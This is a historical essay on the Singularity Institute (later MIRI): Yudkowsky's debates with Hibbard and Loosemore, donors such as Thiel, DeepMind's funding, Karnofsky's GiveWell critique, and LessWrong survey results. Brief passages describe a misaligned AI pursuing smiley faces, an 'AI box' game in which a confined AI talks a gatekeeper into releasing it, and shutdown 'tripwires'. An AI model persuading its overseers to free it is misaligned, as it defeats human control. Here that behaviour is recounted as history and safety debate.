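Motivated stopping means ending the search for flaws as soon as you reach an answer you like. Yudkowsky's chapter on bias describes several versions of the problem. In one experiment, people were shown that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and then tested other triplets. Many tried 8, 10, 12 or 20, 22, 24, found that these fitted too, and concluded that the numbers had to go up by two. The rule was any three rising numbers, and only 21 percent found it. In another experiment, 24 people choosing between two jobs said they were on average 66 percent sure which they would take. All but one took the job they had already leaned towards, so people may stop deliberating long before they believe they have decided.

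A proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, became the test case for this lesson. In a 2001 article, he suggested building machines whose basic emotion would be love for all humans. Simple programs would first learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then use what these programs had learned to define what more powerful machines valued. Yudkowsky asked in his AI chapter whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces.

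In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason". Hibbard pointed out that the story needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky had already answered this point on the mailing lists, two days after he sent out the drafts. He wrote that the machine looks stupid only to people who compare its behaviour with what the programmers wanted. While it is weak, it can't make billions of tiny smileys, so nobody corrects it for counting them as happiness. By the time it can make them, it is too late to correct it. He admitted that he too had been stuck for some years on the comforting thought that a sufficiently clever machine wouldn't be fooled.

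Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails, because a machine can distinguish a smiley from a face perfectly and still pursue whatever its built-in standard rewards. But he also argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and such accuracy does make the smileys less likely. In a 2004 version of his plan, the machine would keep updating its idea of happiness as it learned. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. Whether there is one depends on how learning systems handle new cases. The lesson about stopping therefore gives people a reason to examine a safety plan for longer, but not a way to know what they will find. It also applies to critics, since someone who wants a plan to fail can stop at the first flaw.

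### The quarrel on SL4

Not everyone on SL4, Yudkowsky's own list, accepted the psychology. In spring 2006, during an argument there about how people judge forecasts such as Ray Kurzweil's, he posted the section of his draft on the Linda problem. Richard Loosemore, who had a background in cognitive science, replied on 3 May in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (Loosemore, 2006). He thought people took "bank teller" to mean a teller who isn't a feminist, and that this was an intelligent way to read an odd question.

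He also discussed an experiment in which two groups of students each saw only one of the options. The first group gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people than the second gave to such a flood anywhere in North America. Loosemore suggested that the second group had never thought of earthquakes. This is plausible, but it explains the error more than it excuses it. A flood caused by a California earthquake would also count as a flood in North America, so the two estimates can't both be right.

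Loosemore's other objections are stronger. He noted that forecasters often describe a loose cluster of trends without claiming that all of them will happen together, and so don't commit the fallacy. He also worried that the psychology could lead AI researchers to believe that good thinking consists of judging probabilities, build machines that way, and overlook more powerful mechanisms in the human mind.

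In August the argument turned nasty. Loosemore had tried the problem with the green and red die and chosen the wrong sequence. He said he had been in a hurry and had noticed the proportions of the colours. Yudkowsky replied on 25 August that this was the textbook explanation, since Loosemore had judged by resemblance instead of probability. He said he had only reported "the mainstream conclusions of an experimental science" and told Loosemore to read the literature. Loosemore's message had named several psychologists who he said shared his doubts. Yudkowsky looked up two people named in the message, found no papers by them on heuristics and biases, and concluded that Loosemore didn't know the field existed. One of the two was Philip Johnson-Laird, with whom Loosemore had said he disagreed. The next day Loosemore (2006) reposted his original case in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*.

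Yudkowsky was right about the die, and right that psychologists had tested the "not a feminist" reading and found that it couldn't explain everything. But he made the field sound more united than it was. Hertwig and Gigerenzer had published a version of Loosemore's objection in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*. They criticised "content-blind" standards, which apply the same rule of probability whatever the question is about. Yudkowsky knew of Gigerenzer's school and mentioned it in the same message. Neither Yudkowsky nor Loosemore took the chapter's advice to keep arguments from becoming about psychology. Loosemore had ended his first message by suggesting that researchers with the opposite view might blind themselves to the evidence.

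The quarrel may have improved the chapter. The passage that Loosemore quoted in May doesn't answer his reading of the Linda problem. In the draft dated 31 August, six days after replying to Loosemore, Yudkowsky raises that reading and uses the die to reject it. A year later he took the subject to a bigger audience with his essay *Conjunction Fallacy* and a follow-up, "Conjunction Controversy", dated 20 September 2007.

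### Recruitment or education

Yudkowsky said that he taught rationality partly for the sake of AI. In his LessWrong essay *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, he wrote that the site had a "not-so-hidden agenda", because many causes benefit when people reason better. His own institute was an extreme case of this. After "years of bogging down", he had given up on winning support directly and turned to "the job of creating rationalists". In 2011 he said that people who knew nothing about scope neglect would always prefer a more appealing charity to AI research. He added that the institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he started teaching the basics.

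Some readers had suspected a motive of this kind much earlier. In the comments on "Something to Protect", manuelg was uneasy that the essays might be a way to attract libertarians and people who wanted to live indefinitely, and to label everyone else "sentimentally irrational". His description fit the Extropians quite well, but he didn't mention AI. Yudkowsky had written in the essay that people become more rational when they have something to protect that matters more to them than rationality, but he hadn't named his own cause. When a reader complained about this, he referred them to his website and said that naming the cause would have turned the essay into "overt propaganda".

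This reply counts against a charge of secrecy, since anyone could look up what he worked on. But it also confirms that he sometimes left the cause out on purpose, so a reader could accept several premises of the argument for AI risk before learning that the argument existed. Other critics thought everything on LessWrong was meant to serve that cause. At least one supporter, the economist James Miller, took a similar view and approved of it. Miller, who had given money to the institute, later wrote that Yudkowsky hoped some of his readers' donations would go there.

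The essay on many causes is the best evidence against the simplest version of the charge. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that many of the rationalists he created wouldn't care about his project, "and that's fine". He imagined atheists and campaigners for legal marijuana sharing teaching material, with each group gaining some supporters the other had trained. This required people to be able to stop talking about their own cause, "even though it is the best cause ever". If a group refused to share, the others could stop mentioning it. He also hoped that people with unusual projects would be less lonely if they thought of themselves as rationalists first, because ten of them might then find each other in the same city.

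His fundraising advice fits badly with his essays on scope neglect. He recommended presenting a project as "a cool thing you can do" rather than the best thing, because people don't calculate expected value and may give less if they have to compare charities. Anyone who insisted on ranking causes could do so in a separate forum. The advice is shrewd about donors, but it accommodates the habit those essays were trying to correct.

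Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter gives some grounds for suspecting that the lessons were slanted towards one conclusion. Near the end, it lists about ten reasons why people might fail to act on an existential risk, from excessive optimism to films in which somebody saves the world. All of them explain why people worry too little. The chapter also reports that people greatly overestimate rare causes of death and that vivid stories seem more probable than they are, and either error could lead someone to worry too much about AI. A student who remembered only the list could attribute any sceptic's doubts to bias, but would not know which biases to look for in a believer. Hanson had taught on the same blog and knew the same research, but he still doubted that an intelligence explosion would be sudden.

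## Organisations, conferences and money

Years before he had a blog, Yudkowsky saw rationality as a way to recruit people. In April 2003, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he told the SL4 list that the Singularity Institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality. The institute found its director, Tyler Emerson, in March 2004. By the time Emerson left in early 2009, the institute had moved to California, started an annual conference and found a rich donor.

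At first the institute's funding and allies came mostly from the transhumanist movement. It sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference in 2004 and 2005. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and that December the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match up to $100,000 in donations. Donors reached the limit within two months, and Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors.

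American charities have to state their purpose on their tax forms, so the institute's filings show how its aims changed. Until 2006 its purpose was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. In 2007 it added support for a wider community of researchers. In 2010 it added the aim of improving "the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances", which is close to Bostrom's idea of reducing existential risk and doesn't mention AI.

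The institute also went on paying people to build AI. Ben Goertzel, who wanted to create a general AI as soon as possible, became its director of research in 2007. The next year the institute helped start his OpenCog project with a grant, and Google paid for 11 interns to work on it over the summer. This support is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view at the time that a project could be disastrous even if its builders meant well. The institute later lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

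### The Singularity Summits

In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University, with help from Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil could attract a large audience, and had just published a popular book predicting that people would merge with their machines and stop dying of old age. The other speakers included Max More, Eric Drexler, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Bill McKibben, an environmental writer who opposed human enhancement. The San Francisco Chronicle called the event a coming-out party for transhumanism.

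Hopeful and worried speakers both appeared at the Summit every year until 2012. In 2009 Goertzel spoke about virtual pets and robot children as steps towards a beneficial AI, while Yudkowsky's talk was called "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks". The speakers at the last Summit, in October 2012, included Daniel Kahneman, a founder of the research on bias; Vernor Vinge, who popularised the Singularity; and Kurzweil, its most famous optimist.

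The institute charged nothing for admission to the Summit until 2008. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's examination of the institute's tax filings, puts the cost of the 2007 Summit at $101,577 and reports that the event made a surplus in 2010. The outsider had expected the Summit to lose money, and credited it with raising funds and awareness and helping people meet. He also thought it made strange ideas less shocking, and quoted Yudkowsky's scale of shock levels in support. On that theory, Kurzweil's talks prepared people for Yudkowsky's.

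People who spoke at the same conference didn't necessarily agree. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, watched Kurzweil and Thiel speak and concluded that neither shared the institute's views. Kurzweil seemed to think that safety would come from openness and strong institutions, while Thiel seemed to think that the world needed faster innovation. Karnofsky suspected that they supported the institute because they valued the Summit or ambitious technology in general. If he was right, the Summit attracted money and attention partly because it didn't address the central disagreement.

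### DeepMind

Two of the speakers at the Summit in August 2010, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, were starting an AI company called DeepMind and needed an investor. Legg already knew the institute's ideas well, having argued with Yudkowsky in the comments on Overcoming Bias two years earlier.

By Hassabis's account, which Business Insider took from the New York Times, he went to a party at Thiel's home with a remark about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. He told Thiel that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces count as equal in value. Thiel agreed to meet Hassabis, Legg and their co-founder Mustafa Suleyman the next day, and later invested about $2.25 million. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," Hassabis said. So the Summit and the people around it gave him access to Thiel, but he had chosen Thiel as an investor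 long before.

Thiel's reasons for investing had little to do with safety. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, explains that he was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few others believed in the idea. By late 2012 he found the company too expensive and too mainstream, and stopped investing. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, also invested, but his fund missed the first round, joined the next two, and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. He explained this in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, because some people name him as one of the original backers.

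Two of the institute's most important donors therefore also funded an attempt to build the kind of machine it warned about. An investor can press a company to be careful, though a 1 percent stake gives little influence. Later events suggest that Thiel never shared the institute's worry. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports a 2025 talk in which he described the Antichrist of this century as a Luddite, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant Greta Thunberg, the climate campaigner, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work he had funded for about a decade.

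### Fellows and staff

In 2009 the institute began inviting visiting fellows, mostly students, to live and work with its staff for a few months. Many had discovered the institute through LessWrong. They wrote papers on subjects such as machine ethics. The institute found that later donations from people who had stayed there nearly covered the programme's cost.

Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the staff that February and published his notes. All the fellows got room and board, and some also got $1,500 a month, at a total cost of about $15,000 a month. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey $50,000, and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. At that rate, the fellows and these four salaries cost about $406,000 a year, roughly four-fifths of the institute's reported spending.

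Four members of this small staff had come to the institute by different routes:

- Vassar, president from 2009, came from the transhumanist mailing lists. In 2011 he wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the confusing research on subjects such as diet, partly to prove that there is such a thing as "skill at making sense of the world". In 2012 he left to found MetaMed, a company that gave personalised medical advice. Both projects used careful reasoning for an old transhumanist purpose, better health, and neither had anything to do with AI.
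- Carl Shulman came from the argument about superintelligence. In August 2005 he played the gatekeeper in one of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, in which Yudkowsky took the part of a confined AI and tried to talk his way out. Shulman let him out, as Vinge would have predicted. At the institute he wrote about arms control and intelligence explosions.
- Salamon arrived with a training in mathematics and an interest in forecasting. At the 2009 Summit she gave a talk on shaping the intelligence explosion and another with a rough calculation of how much it is worth to find out what matters. She then moved towards teaching, and co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality.
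- Luke Muehlhauser came from rationality. He had written a blog about atheism before he found LessWrong, and he went from intern in April 2011 to executive director in November.

These labels describe where people started. In 2011 Shulman and Salamon were both working to get the group's ideas into academic journals, and by then all four would have accepted most of the ideas the others had brought.

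### Who paid

In 2007 three people gave the institute $323,000 between them: Thiel $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. The outsider who read the tax filings had assumed that many small donors supported it, and wrote that he "must have been out to lunch." Thiel gave another $250,000 in the year before Karnofsky's interview. According to MIRI's *Top Contributors*, his foundation gave $1,627,000 in total.

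The annual figures come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a digest of the institute's tax returns.

| Year | Donations | Programme income, mostly from the Summit | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,000 | $159,000 | $645,000 |
| 2011 | $664,000 | $282,000 | $956,000 |
| 2012 | $1,006,000 | $295,000 | $1,314,000 |
| 2013 | $1,329,000 | $1,000 | $702,000 |

If Thiel's $250,000 all arrived in 2010, he supplied a third of that year's donations. The institute would have had to cut back sharply if he had lost interest.

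The institute slowly found other donors. Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered to match $125,000 of donations in the winter of 2010 to 2011. The institute told Karnofsky that Tallinn had first spent several days around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to its ideas, and hadn't found anyone. Most donors apply a less fair test, but people who thought the ideas silly had little reason to prepare a rebuttal. Other large donors first heard of the institute through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky began to publish online in February 2010. It taught readers about reasoning through a Harry who has learned the scientific method.

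In November 2009 Willey, then an intern, discovered that somebody had been embezzling from the institute. The theft cost it $118,803 that year, or 22 percent of its $541,080 budget. The institute hired her as its chief compliance officer the next month.

### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky spent about two years looking into the institute before he wrote his full assessment. GiveWell (2010) published his first impressions in June of that year. He believed that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and regretted that people laughed at the subject, but he didn't think the institute was a good place to give money. He planned to attend that year's Summit to learn more. In 2011 he discussed the matter at length with Tallinn, and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, joined their first call. In correspondence released by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn praised the Summit as a place to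 spread the ideas. He also wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut a machine down if it began to misbehave.

Karnofsky posted his conclusions on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. GiveWell would not recommend the institute, and he thought that withholding money would probably do more for its mission than donating. He had three main objections to its case.

Karnofsky thought that a superintelligence built to be Friendly would still be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if the institute designed one, believed it had an airtight argument that the machine was safe, and had 100 of the best-qualified people in the world check it, he put the chance of a catastrophe above 90 percent. He quoted Wei Dai's observation that cryptographers keep finding mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice. He also argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them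 in stages, and the institute seemed to be planning for a single untested attempt. His objection shared Yudkowsky's premise that a powerful machine with slightly wrong goals would be a disaster.

Karnofsky's alternative was to build tools instead of agents. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one. It doesn't drive the car, and it has no goal that would be served by tricking anybody into taking a particular road. Karnofsky said both kinds of program first work out which action would score highest. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the result and the reasoning behind it. If programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step, which is the dangerous one. He complained that the institute assumed any advanced AI would be an agent. The closest he could find to an answer was a 2008 essay in which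 Yudkowsky argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague, because ordinary software already searches for answers without having goals.

The distinction is useful, though it makes people responsible for checking the advice. A driver can see whether a route goes through a lake, but somebody reading a superintelligence's plan for a new drug or an economic policy may have no idea what it would do. Vinge raised the same difficulty about the prisoner's "helpful advice". People also want work done for them, which is why companies now sell AI systems as agents. Karnofsky had considered a version of this argument, in which rival teams build agents to gain power. He replied that anyone so reckless wouldn't bother with a theory of Friendliness either.

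Karnofsky also thought the institute's picture of the future was too specific. Better specialised programs might change the world so much before a general AI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He had told Tallinn that some of the work resembled trying to "design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He put the chance at more than 90 percent that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. He was using against Yudkowsky the kind of argument Yudkowsky had taught his readers to make about detailed stories.

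### Where were the results?

Karnofsky thought the staff believed that they reasoned better than other people, and he saw no good evidence that they did. This was the most awkward part of his critique for a community built on rationality. He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with little. But he compared them to enjoyable essays on what makes a good basketball player, which wouldn't show that their writer could play. As evidence of superior reasoning, he wanted to see successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations.

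Karnofsky thought the belief was also doing harm. When the institute's arguments failed to persuade people, in his view, it too often decided that the audience wasn't rational enough instead of improving the arguments. He also thought it hired and listened to people who already agreed with it.

It was fair to ask what Yudkowsky and his colleagues had achieved, because he had defined instrumental rationality as systematically achieving one's values. Karnofsky quoted Yudkowsky's own warning against calling anyone a rationalist except the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility". Still, people can reason well and have little to show for it, especially in a charity with a handful of staff and a problem that may lie decades away, and rich and famous people can be lucky.

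The staff had given Karnofsky a partial answer in 2011. They were trying to publish in academic journals, and they admitted that they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had begun a programming language called Flare and dropped it after deciding that it solved the wrong problem. Karnofsky suggested that people with rare insight into AI could prove it by selling something harmless, such as translation software. The staff replied that useful knowledge about general AI might help somebody build an unfriendly one first. They may well have been right, but it also meant that they did not have to take the test outsiders would have found most convincing.

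Some supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes were so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this as a case of "Pascal's Mugging", in which anybody can demand money by threatening a large enough disaster. The institute's staff said they rejected the argument too.

### Replies and reforms

Muehlhauser read a draft of the critique and took it well. He thought its complaints were either correct, especially those about past incompetence, or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. In a comment on the post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the organisation was going through "comprehensive changes". He and Yudkowsky published longer replies in the following months.

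Before Karnofsky wrote his critique, the institute had already released a strategic plan and begun to report its progress every month, and Karnofsky called the new leadership a step forward. The critique can't have caused all of the reforms, but it gave Muehlhauser a public list of faults to correct. Timelines credits Muehlhauser with making the institute more professional and improving its reputation among donors.

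GiveWell's project for unusual causes grew into a separate foundation, Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to lead. Despite his earlier judgement of the institute, the foundation had given it more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, about nine times as much as Thiel's foundation had given.

### Dividing the work

In 2011 the institute was teaching people to reason, running a conference about the future and trying to make AI safe, all with a few employees. Karnofsky complained that the staff seemed busier with LessWrong posts and rationality training than with AI. Within about a year of his critique, the institute had given up both the training and the conference.

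The training had grown out of the fellows' programme. When that ended in March 2011, the institute planned a summer "Rationality Bootcamp" in its place. A separate group then took over the teaching under the provisional names Rationality Group and Rationality Org. On 8 May 2012, three days before Karnofsky's post, the institute announced the group's permanent name, the Center for Applied Rationality. Supporters could now fund rationality workshops and AI research separately. The split was partly one of budgets, though, and the leadership overlapped, since Salamon helped run the new centre and later sat on the institute's board.

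In December 2012 Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school that Kurzweil had co-founded, bought the Summit. One supporter, Joshua Fox, welcomed the sale because the Summit had always been "off-topic" for the institute. The institute's programme income fell from $295,000 in 2012 to $1,000 in 2013, but its spending almost halved and donations rose by about a third. By then it evidently had enough donors who cared about the research to do without Kurzweil's audience. It also reported $332,000 from sales of assets in 2012 and $366,000 in 2013. Some of this may be Singularity University's payment, but the published summaries don't itemise it.

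The buyer also got the name, and on 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In April Muehlhauser announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Two years earlier, its staff had told Karnofsky that the central question was how a machine could repeatedly rewrite its own program while keeping the same overall goal.

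Before a machine replaces itself with a better version, it should check that it can trust the new version's reasoning. But a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true, so the machine can't fully verify the reasoning of even an exact copy of itself. Researchers met in November 2012 for the first of a series of workshops on logic, probability and reflection, where they tried to get around this problem by replacing certainty with probabilities.

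Suppose a system has to judge the sentence "This system gives this sentence a probability below one half." If it knows it answered 0.4, it knows the sentence is true and should have answered 1. If it knows it answered 0.6, it knows the sentence is false and should have answered 0. It can consistently answer exactly one half, as long as it can't tell whether its answer is one half or slightly below. A system that knows its own probabilities to within any margin, but never perfectly, can therefore reason about itself without contradiction.

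Paul Christiano, one of the participants, was still developing this work when Karnofsky returned to the subject in October 2013. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said his next job was to write up the field's unsolved problems without delay, and that he might post the first draft on Facebook.

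## What surveys and workshop studies show

Old messages and memoirs mostly record what the most active members thought. Since 2009, volunteers have also surveyed LessWrong's ordinary readers about superintelligence, cryonics and their own reasoning. The answers are a rough measure of how far the three strands had merged among these readers.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who then wrote as Yvain, published the first results in 2009 as *Survey Results*. The 166 respondents had a mean age of 27, and 160 of them were men. Of the 114 who had an opinion about the Singularity, 75 percent preferred Yudkowsky's version and the rest Robin Hanson's. Later surveys were much bigger. The table draws mainly on *Survey Results*, *2011 Survey Results*, *2014 Survey Results* and *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*. The 2016 survey covers a wider group because its organisers also recruited from related blogs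 and forums.

| Year | Responses | Signed up for cryonics | Disaster most people chose | Chose unfriendly AI | Median date for the Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 1.8% | Not reported | Not reported | 2067 |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 4.3% | Engineered pandemic, 17.8% | 16.5% (second) | 2080 |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 4.0% | Engineered pandemic, 22.8% | 14.2% (third) | 2089 |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 4.3% | Engineered pandemic, 20.6% | 16.2% (second) | 2090 |
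| 2016 | 3,083 | 2.9% | Engineered pandemic, 22.5% | 17.2% (third) | 2080 |

### How readers found the site

In 2011, 28 percent of respondents had been part of the community since its time on Overcoming Bias. Another 24 percent had come from other blogs, 18 percent from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel and 11 percent through a friend. By 2014, the novel accounted for 26 percent and Overcoming Bias for only 14 percent.

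Few of the newer readers seem to have come directly from transhumanist sites. Of the 134 people in 2011 who named the blog that had sent them, 18 named Common Sense Atheism, Luke Muehlhauser's old blog, more than named any other. A year later 20 people named it, and three named Accelerating Future, a transhumanist blog. This fits Yudkowsky's hope that lessons in reasoning would bring in people whom a direct appeal would not. But the referral figures don't show whether people who arrived through a friend or a novel already hoped to live for centuries.

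### Cryonics

A cryonics sign-up rate of 3 or 4 percent is very high. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* puts the number of people signed up worldwide at about 2,500, and estimates that such people were about 50,000 times as common among the survey's respondents as one would expect.

Readers chose whether to respond, and those with a cryonics contract may have been especially keen to, but that can't explain the whole difference between LessWrong's sign-up rate and the world average. If the site had ten times as many readers as answered the question in 2016, and none of the others had signed up, the rate would fall to about 0.3 percent, which is still thousands of times the world average. So LessWrong's readership did overlap with committed transhumanists, though nobody knows exactly how much.

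Most readers were also open to cryonics. In 2009, 60 percent were still considering it. Later surveys split this answer into several. In 2014, 37 percent were considering it, 18 percent wanted to sign up but hadn't got around to it, and 8 percent said it wasn't available where they lived. Only 24 percent didn't want it. But the Brain Preservation Foundation notes that 14 percent of those asked in 2016 called the subject one of their major frustrations with the site.

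Few of these people thought cryonics would probably work. Their median estimate of the chance that an average frozen person would one day be revived was 10 percent in 2009, 2011, 2014 and 2016. Of the 48 people in 2016 who had signed up or were finishing the paperwork, 14 answered "yes" when asked whether cryonics as currently practised would work.

A reader who reanalysed 822 of the 2011 responses found something similar after combining three measures of attachment to the community: time spent in it, how much of the Sequences a person had read, and karma, the points members award each other for posts and comments. More attached members gave frozen people a lower chance of revival, yet were more likely to have signed up to be frozen or to be considering it. In 2013, newcomers put the chance of success at 21 percent on average and the most experienced members put it at 15 percent, but none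 of the newcomers had signed up, compared with 13 percent of the most experienced members.

Another reader suggested explanations including luck, higher incomes, and a greater willingness to take long shots after multiplying the probability by the payoff. If the last explanation is right, these members were using the rationalists' arithmetic to justify a transhumanist practice, which is stronger evidence of a merger than holding both interests separately. In 2009 long-standing readers were more optimistic about cryonics than newcomers, but in 2012 there was no difference.

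### Where AI ranked

AI never came first, even on a site founded by Yudkowsky, partly because the question in 2012 and 2016 was which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100. In 2011 and 2014, a quarter of those who gave a date for the Singularity put it at 2150 or later. Many of them could have feared AI more than anything else and still chosen a pandemic as the likeliest disaster of this century.

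One reader pointed out that the question also doesn't match Bostrom's idea of existential risk, because humanity might recover from a plague that killed 95 percent of people. So the ranking shows what readers expected to happen by 2100, but is a poor guide to which danger they thought most worth working on.

The 2011 reanalysis is more informative. More attached members were more likely to choose unfriendly AI, expected the Singularity sooner, and thought humanity less likely to reach 2100 without a catastrophe. One would expect this pattern if the essays persuaded people, but also if readers who found the AI talk silly left. Turnover was high enough for such departures to matter, since around half of 2012 respondents said they had not taken an earlier survey. Separating the two explanations would require surveying the same people when they arrived and again years later.

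In 2014 respondents also rated their agreement with MIRI's mission from 1 to 5, giving it an average of 3.9. They rated MIRI's effectiveness 3.2. Agreement with the mission had a correlation of 0.29 with the belief that someone then alive would reach the age of 1,000, and of 0.22 with belief in cryonics. Squaring these correlations shows that the two beliefs were associated with about 9 percent and 5 percent of the variation in agreement, respectively. Transhumanist hopes and support for AI safety were therefore only loosely linked, and many people must have had one without the other.

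Alexander and a colleague, who went by Yvain and Ozy in earlier write-ups, had noticed a cluster of unusual beliefs. The 2014 results describe it as agreement with the Sequences, and call it weird that people in the cluster seemed to believe less in global catastrophe. This is probably a misreading. In other years the question was how likely humanity was to reach 2100 *without* a catastrophe, and the average answer in 2014, 72 percent, makes sense only if the wording was the same. The correlation of −0.17 between this answer and support for MIRI would then mean that people who thought a catastrophe was more likely supported MIRI slightly more.

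Agreement seldom led to a donation. In 2014 at least three-quarters of those who answered had given nothing to MIRI or the Center for Applied Rationality in the past year. The 2016 totals imply that 100 respondents gave MIRI about $142,000 and 40 gave the Center $127,000. About 250 gave $484,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. That was more than three times as much as MIRI received. By then the wider community included many effective altruists.

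### Changes over time

Concern about AI did not clearly rise between 2011 and 2016. The 2016 analysis reports an increase of one percentage point over 2014, but it compares a share of those who answered the question with a share of everyone who took the survey. Among respondents who picked a disaster, about 17 or 18 percent chose AI in 2011, 2014 and 2016, with a dip in between.

Participation in LessWrong's surveys then fell. *2022 Survey Results* reports 186 responses, nearly half from people who had also taken the survey run by Alexander's newer blog, Astral Codex Ten. LessWrong's survey had 558 responses in 2023 and 279 in 2024, when Astral Codex Ten's had 5,982. Much of the community evidently now reads other sites.

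AI had become much more prominent among those who still answered. The share who worked in AI or studied it rose from 2.8 percent in 2014 to 15.4 percent in 2024, and the median predicted date for the Singularity moved from 2090 to 2040. In 2024, 24 percent considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, and another 29 percent said they "sorta" did.

Transhumanism persisted alongside this. In 2024, 5 percent of respondents (only 13 people) had signed up for cryonics, and about 61 percent wanted to or were considering it. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that somebody now living will reach the age of 1,000 was 25 percent, up from 10 percent in 2014. But half of the respondents had taken earlier surveys, and the organiser was sure that the sample was unusual because 27 percent said the site had featured one of their posts on its front page. A small group of loyal members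 may have kept the old interests while casual readers stopped answering.

Alexander asked about cryonics, the Singularity and living to 1,000 because he already knew that LessWrong's readers talked about them. Even a perfect sample wouldn't fix this problem, which affects much of this history. The surveys can measure how common these beliefs were, but they can't show that anything connected them beyond the site's habits of conversation.

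### Did readers reason better?

The surveys included small tests of calibration. In 2011 respondents guessed when Isaac Newton published his *Principia* and said how sure they were of being close. They were 34 percent sure on average, and 42 percent were right, so as a group they were slightly underconfident. Those who said they were 100 percent sure were less well calibrated, since 29 percent of them were wrong.

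In 2012 the calibration question was when Thomas Bayes was born, and Alexander called the results "atrocious". People who were about 50 percent sure were right only 17 percent of the time. The roughly 210 members with at least two years on the site and a fair amount of karma did no better. Respondents were similarly overconfident the next year, when the question was about the population of Europe.

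A single question is a bad test of calibration, however, because nearly everybody can get a misleading question wrong. Some people in 2013 apparently gave the population of the European Union instead of Europe's, which is about 230 million larger. The 2014 survey had ten questions, and the results looked much better. When readers rated an answer 10 percentage points more likely, it was on average 9.1 points more likely to be right. The figure was 9.3 for people who had read the Sequences and 9.6 for people who had attended one of the Center's workshops. The person who calculated these figures hadn't tested whether such small differences could be due to chance.

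The 2024 survey included a version of the Linda problem. Some respondents gave separate probabilities for two events, one about President Trump's tariffs and the other about cuts to government spending, and averaged 36 percent and 23 percent. Others gave the probability that both would happen, and averaged 26 percent. That figure should have been no higher than 23 percent, the lower of the two separate averages. The gap is small enough to be chance, and the wording differed slightly between the groups. But careful reasoners should have put the combination clearly below either event, unless they thought the cuts would almost never happen without the tariffs. The result is disappointing for a site where the conjunction fallacy is a standard lesson.

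### Testing the workshops

The Center for Applied Rationality taught its techniques in multi-day workshops. One of them, goal factoring, means listing the purposes an activity serves and looking for better ways to achieve each. In the 2024 survey, 7 of the 19 people who had been to the Center's classes said they felt very comfortable using it, compared with 19 of the 169 who hadn't. As one reader pointed out, the classes may have taught the skill or attracted people who already had it. The survey also didn't test whether people could use the technique, only how confident they felt.

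The Center's own 2015 follow-up had a related weakness, because it had no control group. Participants filled in a questionnaire before their workshop and another about a year later, and reported improvements in areas such as well-being. But people often sign up for a course when they are dissatisfied with their lives, and many would have felt better a year later anyway. Those who had enjoyed the workshop may also have been more likely to return the second questionnaire, or to notice improvements because they had paid for them.

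A randomised trial deals with the first of these problems, because chance decides who gets the training. The Center ran one in its early years, but it was too small to detect a modest benefit. A trial needs about 230 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the average benefit found in the largest review of debiasing research. Only 109 people in the entire 2014 survey had attended a workshop. The Center's studies therefore show neither that its workshops made people reason better nor that they failed.

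### The change of focus

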